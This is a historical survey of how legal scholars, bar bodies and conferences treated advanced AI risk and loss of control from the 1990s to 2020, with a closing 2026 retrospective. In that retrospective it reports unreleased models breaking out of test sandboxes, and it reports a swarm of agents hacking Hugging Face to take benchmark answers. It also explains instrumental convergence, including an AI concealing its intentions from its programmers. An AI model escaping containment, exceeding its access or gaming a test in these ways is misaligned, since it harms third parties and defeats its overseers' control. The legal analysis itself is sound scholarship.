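# How the legal profession engaged with advanced AI risk before large language models

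## Legal concepts and earlier writing, before 2010

Advanced AI risk is the risk that highly capable, general artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause very large harm, up to human extinction. Much of the worry concerns loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The British mathematician Irving John Good was already writing in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can. Lawyers came to the subject late. Between about 2010 and 2020, law professors, bar associations and a new series of conferences on robots worked on how law should treat machines that act on their own. Most asked who pays when a robot hurts someone, whether a machine could count as a person in law, or how lawyers should use AI in their own work. A few asked whether law should prepare for AI that humans cannot control.

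The year 2020 is a sensible end point because the American company OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It could draft, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, to the public. Until then, lawyers writing about AI usually had in mind a driverless car, a drone or a program with a single job. The 2020 boundary is rough, since most lawyers first encountered the new models through ChatGPT.

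The profession's institutions differ considerably in power. Law reviews are journals of legal scholarship, and in the United States law students edit most of them. A law review article has no legal force, but it can influence the law if a judge, legislator or agency adopts its argument. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary national association of lawyers. It cannot make law or license or discipline lawyers, but it writes model rules of professional conduct that the states adopt in their own versions. State bars have more direct power over lawyers. In many states a lawyer must belong to the state bar to practice, and the bar often investigates complaints and publishes ethics opinions, though the state's highest court usually has the final say on who may practice.

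The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, published an essay on the law of "artilects", AI systems far more capable than humans. The essay's author had served on the editorial committee for an ABA section's Digital Signature Guidelines and had contributed to Utah's Digital Signature Act and the federal law on electronic signatures.

### When a machine injures a bystander

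Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a woman on a sidewalk. A shop operates the robot, one company built it, and another wrote its software. The woman can sue under tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever is responsible.

If she sues for negligence, she has to show that the shop or one of the companies failed to take reasonable care, for example that the shop sent the robot out knowing its brakes were worn. Under strict liability she would not need to prove carelessness, but American courts reserve that rule for a short list of cases, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability makes makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. A wrongly assembled brake is a defect even if the factory was careful. A dispute over the robot's design is harder because it often depends on whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is much like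 asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

A plaintiff must also prove causation, whichever rule she relies on. The clearest account of this for software is *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) by Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor. Karnow explains that courts require two kinds of causation. The first is cause in fact, which means roughly that the injury would not have happened but for what the defendant did. Strict liability requires it too. In a 1948 California case, two people fired in the victim's direction and nobody could tell whose shot had hit. The court held both liable unless one could prove innocence, which shifted the burden of proof but kept the requirement.

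The other is proximate cause, the rule judges use to decide which causes in fact should carry legal responsibility. Karnow gives the example of a factory that burns down after somebody strikes a match. People would ordinarily blame the match, but if the factory tests matches in a room full of inert gas and oxygen leaks in, they will blame the leak.

Judges decide this largely by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm. A robot that hits a pedestrian is an easy case. If a stranger had broken into the robot's controls and steered it at the woman, the shop might argue that the break-in was a superseding cause, an event so unexpected that it ends the responsibility of everyone who acted before it. Views of what is foreseeable change over time. Karnow notes that bars were once not liable for the drunk customers they watched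 drive away, but by the 1990s some were.

Karnow argued that these rules would break down for "intelligent agents", programs that gather information and act on it without asking. He expected people to hand decisions over to shifting groups of these programs spread across many computers. His example is Alef, an imaginary system that guides air traffic. Aircraft makers write some of its component programs, pilots and control-tower staff write others, and Alef generates more itself. Alef might take a plane's rapid loss of altitude for a fuel problem when the plane had just missed a collision. Or, because proximity warnings go off long before a crash is imminent, it might start routing planes too close to obstacles. Engineers could forbid each mistake once they had seen it, but nobody could list the mistakes in advance, and enough fixed limits would remove the flexibility that made Alef useful.

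Karnow reasoned that no single programmer or pilot could have foreseen the particular failure, so courts should treat Alef's bad decision as a superseding cause, like freak weather, and not hold the humans liable. Suing the software would not help the victim either, because a program cannot defend itself in court or pay damages, and the group of programs that caused the harm may have changed or dispersed by the time anyone investigates.

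Whether the accident was foreseeable depends largely on how one describes it. Karnow accepts that courts ask about the type of harm, and a collision is the type of harm to expect from bad air traffic control, whatever strange inference led to it. A judge who describes the event as "a collision" will find it foreseeable, while one who describes it as "a misread change in altitude" may not. Karnow stresses that judges disagree about such things, but this supports only the conclusion that the outcome of these lawsuits would be hard to predict, not his stronger claim that the doctrine of proximate cause is "useless" for them.

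Karnow proposed a body called the Turing Registry, to which developers would submit programs for inspection. The Registry would check how well a program responds to remote instructions, how much supervision it needs and what it can decide alone, then quote a premium that rose with the program's intelligence. Programs able to reach power grids or nuclear plant controllers would cost the most to cover. The Registry would insert an encrypted certificate in each covered program, and airlines or hotels would turn away any program without one, so the scheme would enforce itself without a statute. When a certified program was a cause in fact of a loss, the Registry would pay without inquiring into fault or proximate cause. Karnow thought ordinary insurance could not do this, because policies exclude things like the policyholder's willful acts, and every exclusion leads lawyers to argue about causes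 again.

Karnow acknowledged weaknesses in the Registry. Programs that rewrite themselves might outgrow their certificates, and inspectors would have trouble estimating the danger. The Registry might not cover people outside the network, such as a neighborhood that loses its electricity because Alef has diverted the supply, and it might have to cap what it paid per program, site or event. The cap is the most relevant of these limits to advanced AI risk. An insurer can price many modest losses that happen independently, but a single loss larger than the whole fund defeats the arrangement, and a cap leaves the victims to bear the rest. Karnow had described machines whose conduct humans could not foresee and could not prevent without banning such programs, but he treated this as a problem of compensation. He kept to the same diagnosis in a later book chapter, *The application of traditional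 tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), where he judged negligence and strict liability likely insufficient for autonomous robots.

### Legal persons, and an AI as trustee

Nobody can sue a program, because a program is not a legal person. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name, and the familiar example besides a human being is the company. If the shop with the delivery robot is a company, the injured woman sues the company itself. The company owns the robot, signs the contract with the maker and pays damages from its own funds, while its shareholders normally lose no more than they put in. A company can do all this without a mind. It does not have all the rights of a human being, because each kind of legal person has its own set of rights and duties.

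The law has extended legal personhood well beyond human beings. Roman temples and medieval church buildings held rights, and admiralty courts can find a ship "guilty". In a 1925 Indian case, a court appointed counsel for a family idol in a dispute over its custody. These examples come from *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* by Lawrence Solum (1992), then a law professor in Los Angeles. Solum wanted to get past the stalemate among philosophers over whether machines can think by asking what a court would have to decide and whether the answer would have practical consequences. His essay was the only article McGinnis (2010) cited in *Accelerating AI* when he remarked that AI had had little place in legal scholarship.

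Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who holds property and manages it for someone else's benefit, for example by investing a dead parent's savings and paying the income to the children. He imagined this happening in stages. At first a program picks shares, sends out payments and files the tax return, while a human makes the final decisions. Later the program invests better than people do, and those who set up trusts instruct the human trustee to follow its advice. One person can then oversee thousands of trusts and hardly look at any of them. Finally, somebody decides to leave the human out, to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

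One objection is that an AI cannot bear responsibility, since it has no money to repay a loss and no body to jail. Solum answered the first part with insurance. If an AI could insure itself against its own mistakes, perhaps more cheaply than a human could, the victim of a careless investment would be paid, which is the main purpose of liability for carelessness. He found punishment harder to address. If its purpose is to deter theft, a program incapable of stealing needs none. But if punishment is about what a wrongdoer deserves, applying it to a program makes little sense. Solum left this difficulty open, observing that criminal law already faces it with companies. He also admitted in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information it had collected from other AIs.

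The other objection is about judgment. Solum took an illustration from a standard summary of American trust law, in which the terms of a trust order the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and a revolution follows. A human trustee would stop, or ask a court, but a simple program might keep buying at the low prices. A trustee may also have to be fair between a beneficiary who needs income now and one who will inherit later, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Careful drafting could avoid some of these problems, with a human substitute available for emergencies. Yet the law has no separate category of trustee for simple trusts, so Solum concluded that an AI would have to be able to handle all of a trustee's duties before the existing rules could admit it. He was willing to consider a limited kind of trustee, provided that it did not abandon the trust whenever an unexpected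 lawsuit arrived. He thought the machine's inner life was irrelevant, since the question for a trustee is whether it can do the job.

The question of consciousness arises again in Solum's other scenario, which he set in the indefinite future. An AI that talks and acts much as a person does claims constitutional rights for its own sake, and sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Solum found the objection that only humans can be persons close to the reasoning of slave owners, though he conceded that he could not refute someone who simply drew the line at human biology. Another objection is that an AI must lack something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum answered that arguments about souls rest on religious premises that courts in a plural society should not use. On consciousness, feelings and free will, he thought jurors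 would go by experience. If the AIs they dealt with every day behaved as only conscious beings do, jurors would tend to believe the claim, unless science showed that the behavior was a hollow imitation. To the objection that makers own what they make, he replied that parents make children and do not own them.

In this discussion Solum raised the possibility that AIs, once they were legal persons, "might take over", since they might be cleverer than humans and, in effect, immortal. He called this the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument, illustrated it with the film *Terminator 2* and found it hard to take seriously. Even if the danger were real, he argued, it would be no reason to deny AIs legal personhood, because "the solution is not to create them in the first place." This is logically sound, but it moves the problem of advanced AI risk from the law of persons to the question of who may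 build what, which Solum did not discuss. The passage is one paragraph of a 57-page essay, and later writers took up other parts of it. The proposals of the 2010s to make machines legal persons returned to its issues of payment and blame, and *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* (2016) opened with its two scenarios.

### Risks that fall on everyone at once

An injured person has a remedy when she survives, can identify a defendant and can collect damages. Lawsuits are ex post rules, which apply after harm has happened, while ex ante rules, such as licensing, apply before it. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only up to a point, because a firm with ten million dollars loses no more from a ten-billion-dollar disaster than from a ten-million-dollar one. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The worst outcomes of advanced AI might also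 leave no court to award damages.

Peter Huber coined the term "public risk" in a 1985 law review article, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016). He meant threats to health or safety that come from central or mass production, spread widely, and lie largely outside the "direct understanding and control" of the person who bears them. Living downwind of a nuclear power station is a public risk, while climbing a ladder in the rain is a private one. Early writers on public risk were concerned with nuclear technology, pollution and mass-produced goods. Such dangers strain the ordinary lawsuit, and the subtitle of Huber's article, *The Hazards of Public Risk Management in the Courts*, reflects his doubts about leaving them to judges. Computers entered this literature later, when Scherer applied the term to AI.

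Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote about the largest public risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) describes the book as a study of four risks that could end advanced human civilization or do worse: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction set off by a physics experiment, abrupt climate change and pandemics started by terrorists. Posner argued that governments neglect such events because people find them hard to think about. According to the publisher's summary at the bookseller Powell's, he proposed combining cost-benefit analysis with much closer international cooperation, a pragmatic attitude to civil liberties and a legal profession that understands science.

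Cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe starts by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. If an experiment carries a one-in-a-million chance of a loss worth 100 trillion dollars, the expected loss is 100 million dollars, and the experiment should not go ahead if its benefits are worth less than that. Posner wanted a federal agency to run this analysis for scientific projects that might go catastrophically wrong. This is an ex ante rule, meaning it would apply to people before they run a dangerous experiment. The libertarian reviewer in Mises Daily disliked this advance review because it would give the state one more task.

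The same method could apply to a laboratory building a very capable AI, but it requires a probability estimate. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a risk specialist's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the book's subject as events with extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities. Asteroids are the easiest of Posner's cases to assign a probability, because astronomers can count them and geologists can date old craters, but there is no such record of machines escaping human control.

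Posner's book warned of "superintelligent robots" that might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", as quoted in the Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*. It placed them, along with self-copying microscopic machines, outside the four main dangers, which got most of the book's attention and its detailed remedies. The summary at Labyrinth Books lists conquest by superintelligent robots among the possible extinction events, but the one at Powell's leaves it out. The *University of Miami Law Review* ran a book note, *Anti-Prognostication*, but the complaint about AI came from outside the legal profession. In a January 2005 review, *Catastrophe*, the blogger and stock market speculator Peter (2005) praised Posner's survey of civilization-threatening risks as thorough but was disappointed that he had given so little attention to AI.

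## Loss of control and extinction in the law reviews, 2010 to 2017

Posner wrote only a few lines about robot takeover, in a book about other catastrophes. Over the next thirteen years, three American lawyers discussed it at greater length in law reviews. John McGinnis, a professor at Northwestern University, thought the fear exaggerated and wanted the government to fund safer AI. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, took loss of control more seriously and outlined a statute. Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington, thought talk of extinction distracted from harm that AI was already doing.

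### McGinnis and "friendly AI"

McGinnis published *Accelerating AI* in April 2010, in the online companion to the *Northwestern University Law Review*. He wrote about "strong AI", meaning machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He expected such machines to surpass people soon after they first existed, because they could help improve themselves. He knew lawyers might take this for science fiction and reminded them that travel to the moon had once been science fiction too.

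McGinnis argued that strong AI was plausible, starting from the view that thinking does not depend on what the thinker is made of, so a computer could in principle do what a brain does. He then pointed to the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which led some forecasters to expect computers to match the brain's raw capacity between 2025 and 2030. Software was the weakest part of his case. He admitted that the difficulties were daunting, but noted that computers had beaten the best chess players since 1997 and could by then steer cars through city traffic.

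McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people would not be able to control strong AI. Joy wanted "relinquishment", the abandonment of technologies that could lead to it. McGinnis thought that no law could bring this about. If the United States gave up the research alone, hostile states would have more reason to pursue it. A treaty would have to bind those same states, and Iran and North Korea had shown how hard that was even for nuclear weapons, which need large plants. There were many possible routes to AI, and a researcher could follow one in a garage. Joy also suggested a kind of Hippocratic oath for engineers. McGinnis replied that many would refuse to take it, that governments would stop others from keeping it, and that nobody could tell in advance which discoveries would matter.

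McGinnis also thought Joy was wrong to fear that machines would have the same drives as animals. Animals put themselves and their relatives first because ancestors that did so left more descendants. An AI has no such ancestry, so he saw no reason to assume that it would want power. He allowed that developers might breed AIs in tournaments where each version has to defeat the others, or that a will to power might emerge unplanned from research. He thought the more likely danger was a machine indifferent to human welfare, which might solve a problem in a way that hurt people. He considered indifference "much more easily cured" than malevolence, since programmers could make the machine weigh human values.

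Most of the argument depends on that last step, which McGinnis covered in two or three sentences. He supported it with a document from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, whose own staff considered the programming a very hard unsolved problem.

McGinnis wanted the government to pay for "friendly AI", meaning AI of human ability that would not decide on its own to harm people. A friendly AI with a head start might help people find ways to contain less friendly ones and give governments early warning of dangers from other new technologies. Officials did not know enough to write requirements for it, or to define the finished product well enough to offer a prize, so he proposed copying the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would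 choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards, with a modest budget at first and more money if the program worked. The Singularity Institute seemed to him to want the government to stay out instead.

If, as claimed, almost anybody could build strong AI in a garage with few resources, publicly funding a friendly version would not guarantee that it came first.

### Scherer on losing control

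In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far cleverer than people could be extremely hard to control. Scherer's article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, posted online in May 2015 and published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* the next spring, cited Bostrom for the possibility that AI progress might speed up sharply. It also quoted Bostrom's point that a machine could know exactly what its makers had meant and still be indifferent to it. The people Scherer thanked for comments included Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute (by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Daniel Dewey, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. McGinnis and Scherer thus drew on the same small circle but reached different conclusions.

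Scherer listed several ways in which people might lose control of an AI system: a corrupted file, a security breach, a machine that reacts faster than anyone can intervene, or flawed programming. Flawed programming interested him most because the loss of control might then result from a deliberate design choice. He distinguished the loss of *local* control, when those legally responsible for operating and supervising the system can no longer control it, from the loss of *general* control, when no human can. If the shop from the earlier example cannot stop its delivery robot but the manufacturer can, the loss is local.

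Scherer wrote that general loss of control would not by itself be a disaster if the machine's objectives matched the public's. He doubted that anyone could ensure this, since human values are so hard to define. He took an example from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a machine instructed to minimize human suffering might conclude that it should end the human race, because people always find ways to suffer. The machine would act without malice. McGinnis had treated this kind of indifference as the easier problem, but Scherer gave reasons to think it was the harder one.

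Scherer wrote that if such machines proved more than a theoretical possibility, the law would have to act before they did harm. He thought ordinary problems of control would arise even if they did not, and he pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another shook the American stock market within minutes.

### Four obstacles to regulation

To regulate an activity before it causes harm, regulators have to find the people doing it. This was easy with nuclear plants and chemical works, which were expensive and visible and employed many workers. Scherer described AI research as different in four ways. It could be discreet, since anyone with a laptop could do it without visible infrastructure. It could be diffuse, with people in several countries working on one project with no contract between them. It could be discrete, because programmers often build a system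 from parts that strangers wrote years earlier for other purposes. And it could be opaque, since companies keep their code secret and outsiders may be unable to work out what it does.

Scherer used scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning code, to show that AI developers can be widely dispersed and can build components without coordinating. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it, and on one day that month people in at least four countries made nineteen. A programmer who contributes to such a library cannot know what others will build with it. To explain opacity, he contrasted AI with the car, which has about 30,000 parts. Makers and mechanics understand how those parts work together, but a buyer of AI software might have no way to find a defect in its design. Scherer added that a company could respond to strict rules by moving its researchers abroad.

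Scherer still thought regulation was feasible. Courts had long divided responsibility among the makers of car parts, and legislatures could require companies to publish code or reward them for openness. He had no similar remedy for discreet and diffuse research, but predicted that it would matter less than people feared. Google had paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and other large technology companies were spending heavily. If computing power proved crucial, small groups would fall further behind. Estimates put the brain's capacity at about a billion billion operations a second, roughly thirty times that of the fastest supercomputer of 2015. Governments, research institutions and large companies owned nearly all the machines close to that supercomputer's size. Scherer concluded that the most significant advances would probably come from organizations that regulators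 could easily identify.

The same spending weakened McGinnis's proposal. Public grants for safety research would be tiny compared with private investment, and a company could ignore the findings unless it was required to use them.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts

In the most lawyerly part of his article, Scherer considered which part of government was best suited to regulate AI, a question he believed nobody had yet asked. Legislatures have democratic legitimacy, so he wanted them to decide how much risk the public should accept and whether only humans should do some tasks, such as police and military ones. But legislators know little about technology and have little time to learn. After the 2012 elections, for example, one party's campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four or five hours a day on fundraising and "outreach" calls.

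Agencies can hire specialists, investigate independently and write rules before anyone gets hurt. Their advantage shrinks when a technology is new, because the few people who understand it can earn far more in industry. The dominant approach to AI had also changed repeatedly, so experts on one generation of systems might misjudge the next. Federal rulemaking is slow enough that a rule might come after the product had caused harm or become obsolete.

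Courts are good at finding out what happened in one case and dividing the blame. But they have to wait for a lawsuit, and they see only the lawsuits that lawyers find worth bringing. Scherer expected these to concern conspicuous products such as driverless cars, even if other systems were more dangerous. Juries hear the parties' hired experts, and they learn about the one time a product failed but little about the many times it worked. Scherer thought courts might therefore be too harsh on a new technology, and also too slow for one that was changing quickly.

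### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer proposed a statute that would give each institution the work he thought it did best. Congress would pass the Act, whose stated purpose would be to make AI safe, secure, susceptible to human control and aligned with human interests. The Act would create an agency with a board to make policy and a staff to certify individual systems. Scherer declined to define AI himself. The board would write the legal definition, and Congress would have to approve it because it would determine what the agency could regulate.

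A company would first test its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. The rules might, for example, forbid testing on networked computers, on robots that could handle objects, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. The company would then give the agency its complete source code, a description of the test environments, the results, and anything else relevant to safety. Agency staff would run their own tests and judge the system against published standards, which might cover physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of human control. They could certify it for some uses only, and new versions of a certified system would go through a shorter review.

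The agency could not ban anything, but tort law would give companies a reason to seek certification. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, and if the companies responsible were insolvent, could claim the shortfall from a fund the agency administered. Everyone who had developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused. The victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, who could then recover shares from the rest. Courts would hear these cases and, where someone had altered a certified system, decide when it had stopped being the version the agency approved. Those responsible from that point on would lose the protection of certification.

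The scheme's incentives are clever, but they have little effect on a judgment-proof company. The fund would not help that company's victims either, because it covers only certified systems. Scherer defended the scheme by saying that he wanted to start a conversation and that an agency able to ban products might stifle innovation. But he conceded that if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk, the law might need something like the process for new medicines, which companies cannot sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

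*Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) opposed early government action and argued for "permissionless innovation". People should be free to develop a technology, on this view, unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and society can deal with any problems later. That rule is reasonable for accidents from which people can recover and learn, but it gives no guidance for a general loss of control, after which there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

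### The White House and the Beneficial AI conference

The federal government was taking up the subject while Scherer's article was going to press. Calo reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that he had found no congressional hearings on AI before 2016. That year the Obama White House held workshops and published three reports. Calo hosted the first workshop, on law and governance, in Seattle in May. Another, in Pittsburgh, dealt with safety and control.

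The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published the main report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2016. The report described the possibility that machines might design ever better machines until humans could no longer understand or control them. The council agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: address the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and fund research on the longer-term ones. It also wanted officials to watch for milestones that might signal a leap in ability. A companion research plan, published the same month, called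 for work on confining systems during testing and on keeping self-modifying programs to their designers' goals.

The council's reasoning was sound for research and for hiring experts, which are useful in either case, but it does not hold for every policy. Scherer had just explained that a catastrophic risk might justify requiring approval before sale, a measure he would otherwise have avoided. An agency to grant that approval takes years to build, so a government that waits for the milestone may begin too late.

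In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, held its Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar in California. Scherer's talk there, *Public Risk Management for A.I.* (2017), went through the four obstacles again and then gave an unexpectedly hopeful account of industry standards. He acknowledged that self-regulation usually produces either weak standards or strong ones that nobody enforces. But he thought AI companies were not waiting for a disaster and had welcomed lawyers and ethicists, and he named the Partnership on AI, an industry body, and OpenAI as examples. If the industry reached a real consensus and wrote it down, courts could adopt it as part of the duty of care, and a company that ignored the standard would risk losing a negligence suit. He told the audience that there was a rare opportunity to shape policy "without going to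 a government for approval."

Judges do treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they can demand more. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry could be careless. But a standard enters the law this way only after someone has suffered harm and sued, the weakness Scherer had found in courts the year before.

### Calo on the "AI apocalypse"

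Calo was already well known for his work on robots when he wrote *Artificial Intelligence Policy* for a symposium of the *UC Davis Law Review*. Most of the essay is a guide for policymakers to issues such as biased algorithms, privacy and lost jobs. The last part, "On the AI Apocalypse", explains why he left out extinction. He did not think AI posed an existential threat "in anything like the foreseeable future", and he identified Bostrom's book as the usual source of the idea.

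His leading reason was that no known technique led to general intelligence. A machine could beat anyone at chess, but he saw nothing in the literature that pointed toward modeling the whole intelligence of even a lower mammal. An Australian computer scientist had told him that after some sixty years of research, robots were about as smart as insects. Many researchers held similar views in 2017, but his argument was weaker as a forecast, because a field seldom knows beforehand how it will reach a breakthrough. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, years before most experts expected it.

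Calo added that the people raising the alarm, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom, had not worked in AI. But he acknowledged in a footnote that a handful of experts shared the worry, including Russell, co-author of the field's main textbook. He had also heard established computer scientists voice versions of it at conferences. In any case, the argument has to be judged on its content, and Calo, a law professor with no formal training in AI, was also relying on the judgment of others.

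He also doubted that a superintelligent machine would want to rule. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had remarked that computers do not have testosterone. This is close to McGinnis's point about evolution, but it applies only to the fear of a machine that hates people or craves power, and the better argument for concern assumes neither motive. As an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016) put it, an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". Whatever its goal, it would have a reason to acquire resources, avoid interference and conceal its intentions from its programmers, because doing so would help it reach that goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

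Calo did consider one case of this kind, Bostrom's machine that destroys the Earth to make paperclips. He found it implausible because the machine would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. The reply is that a machine's skill in reaching a goal is separate from its choice of goal. Scherer had already quoted Bostrom's version of this reply, in which the machine may understand that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips and still have no reason to stop. Calo's objection has some force against a crude version of the story, since developers would presumably notice and correct many odd goals in weaker systems before building a stronger one. The real disagreement is over how reliably they could do so, which Calo did not discuss.

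In a footnote, Calo pointed out that Bostrom had argued elsewhere that we probably live in a computer simulation made by our descendants. If AI is going to kill everyone, Calo reasoned, there will be no descendants to make the simulation, so Bostrom must be wrong about something. But in his paper on simulations, Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true. One of them is that nearly all civilizations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, so the two positions are compatible.

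Calo was more worried about people who might use AI to attack society, such as by compromising nuclear security or destabilizing markets. He thought there was only a narrow path from such attacks to the end of humanity. He did not mention biological weapons, which have since become a standard example. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposed strict liability for developers of the most powerful models, and its first example was an AI that helps someone develop a bioweapon.

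Calo thought his strongest argument was opportunity cost. Policymakers have limited time, AI was already doing damage, and worry about a remote danger could discourage research on present harms. He quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the trouble with computers was that they were too stupid and had already taken over the world. But Calo offered no evidence that concern about extinction had taken money or attention from anything else. Some of his own recommendations, such as safety certification and more technical experts in government, would help with both present harms and extinction risk. He also accepted that a small chance of an enormous loss deserved some attention, which is how Posner had reasoned about asteroids. The remaining dispute is over how much attention, which depends heavily on how likely the loss is.

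### The predictions in 2026

Scherer was right that organizations regulators can easily identify would lead AI development. The strongest models of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and computing power did prove crucial. He had not foreseen that two of the three would be new companies. Their size did not make their work easy to observe, so research at a famous company could still be discreet in Scherer's sense. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that unreleased models at leading AI companies broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them during testing, and attempted cyberattacks. In one case, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It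 That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

The episode is also a clear case of what he called a loss of local control. His definition concerns whether the people responsible for a system can control it and does not mention whether they know they have lost control, which turned out to matter. The testing rules he imagined in 2016 barred networked computers to prevent this kind of escape. But his Act would have exempted tests that followed the agency's rules from strict liability, so victims of an escape during such a test would presumably have had to prove negligence.

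One of McGinnis's two arguments against bans, that there would be nothing to inspect, is no longer reasonable. Leading models are now built in large data centers, which are easier to find than small research groups. His other argument, rivalry between states, still applies. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace of development, and LawAI published its proposal for an agreement with China in response. It is still unclear whether two rival governments would keep such an agreement.

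Calo's claim that nothing in the field pointed toward general intelligence has held up worst. In June 2017, months before his essay appeared, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Hardly anyone saw its full significance then, so his mistake was common. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and break into computer networks, though its makers had not designed it for any one of these tasks. The Hugging Face breach also bears on his objection to the paperclip story. Porcaro notes that the agents reportedly took the answers to a benchmark, a standard test of hacking skill. Breaking into another company for something so trivial is far from overpowering humanity, but it shows that a system can have both considerable ability and a narrow goal.

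McGinnis and Calo both returned to the subject and kept their positions. In July 2017 Musk urged US state governors to regulate AI, and McGinnis responded with *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, in Law & Liberty. He still recommended grants for friendly AI and thought the danger smaller than Musk did. But he was now more concerned about China, whose large population would give it more data for training AI. He now wanted the United States to offer permanent residence, after security vetting, to foreign scientists with doctorates and to doctoral students in computer science.

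Calo wrote again in 2023, in the magazine Undark, after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He still called the risk low and saw "no obvious path" from current models to a machine that could form a hostile intent or escape every effort to contain it. But he could no longer say that the people who worried had no experience in the field, since many signers built AI for a living. He now suspected their motives, arguing that talk of extinction cost companies less than repairing present harm and advertised how powerful their products were. The warning could still be correct even if he was right on both points, and he acknowledged that most of the signers he knew were sincere.

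Scherer's article has not changed since September 2016. His emphasis shifted most clearly in a hopeful talk in January 2017, where he cited OpenAI as a reason for optimism. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine years later.

Lawyers still make Calo's argument about distraction. Matthew Butterick, who represents authors and other plaintiffs in copyright suits against AI companies, predicted in 2024 that a catastrophe was more likely to come from a failure of alignment, meaning an AI that does not do what people intend, than from a malevolent machine. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls that prediction "ripening" but considers extinction scenarios an outlet for fear that does not help anyone find realistic policies. Fewer lawyers now need persuading that loss of control is a legal subject. In 2010 McGinnis appealed to the moon landing to justify raising it, but in November 2026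 Harvard Law School held a public forum on how government should respond to the Hugging Face attack (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

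## The We Robot conferences and the start of robot law, 2012 to 2020

Calo wrote about extinction mainly to explain why he was leaving it out. Most of his work was in robot law, a field that developed around an annual conference called We Robot. Michael Froomkin, a University of Miami law professor who wrote mainly about privacy and internet governance, chaired the first meeting in Miami on April 21 and 22, 2012. Accounts differ on who founded the conference. The University of Miami School of Law, in *We Robot*, credits Froomkin alone, while the University of Ottawa (2020) calls Froomkin and Calo co-creators. The journalist Wendy Grossman, who has missed only one meeting, adds Ian Kerr, a professor of law and ethics at Ottawa, in *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (netwars, 2026). In 2012, Calo moderated a panel and Kerr co-wrote two of the papers. Calo chaired the 2013 meeting.

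In the Miami New Times article *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012), Froomkin compared robotics to the internet of 25 years earlier, except that robots can hurt people. The headline was a joke. The article's example was a police robot that shoots an innocent teenager, where the blame might fall on the police, the manufacturer or the programmers. Froomkin wanted lawyers and engineers to discuss such cases while robots were new enough to change. He thought better design would avoid some problems and small changes in the law would solve others, but in some cases he expected a real conflict between what robots could do and policies that people valued.

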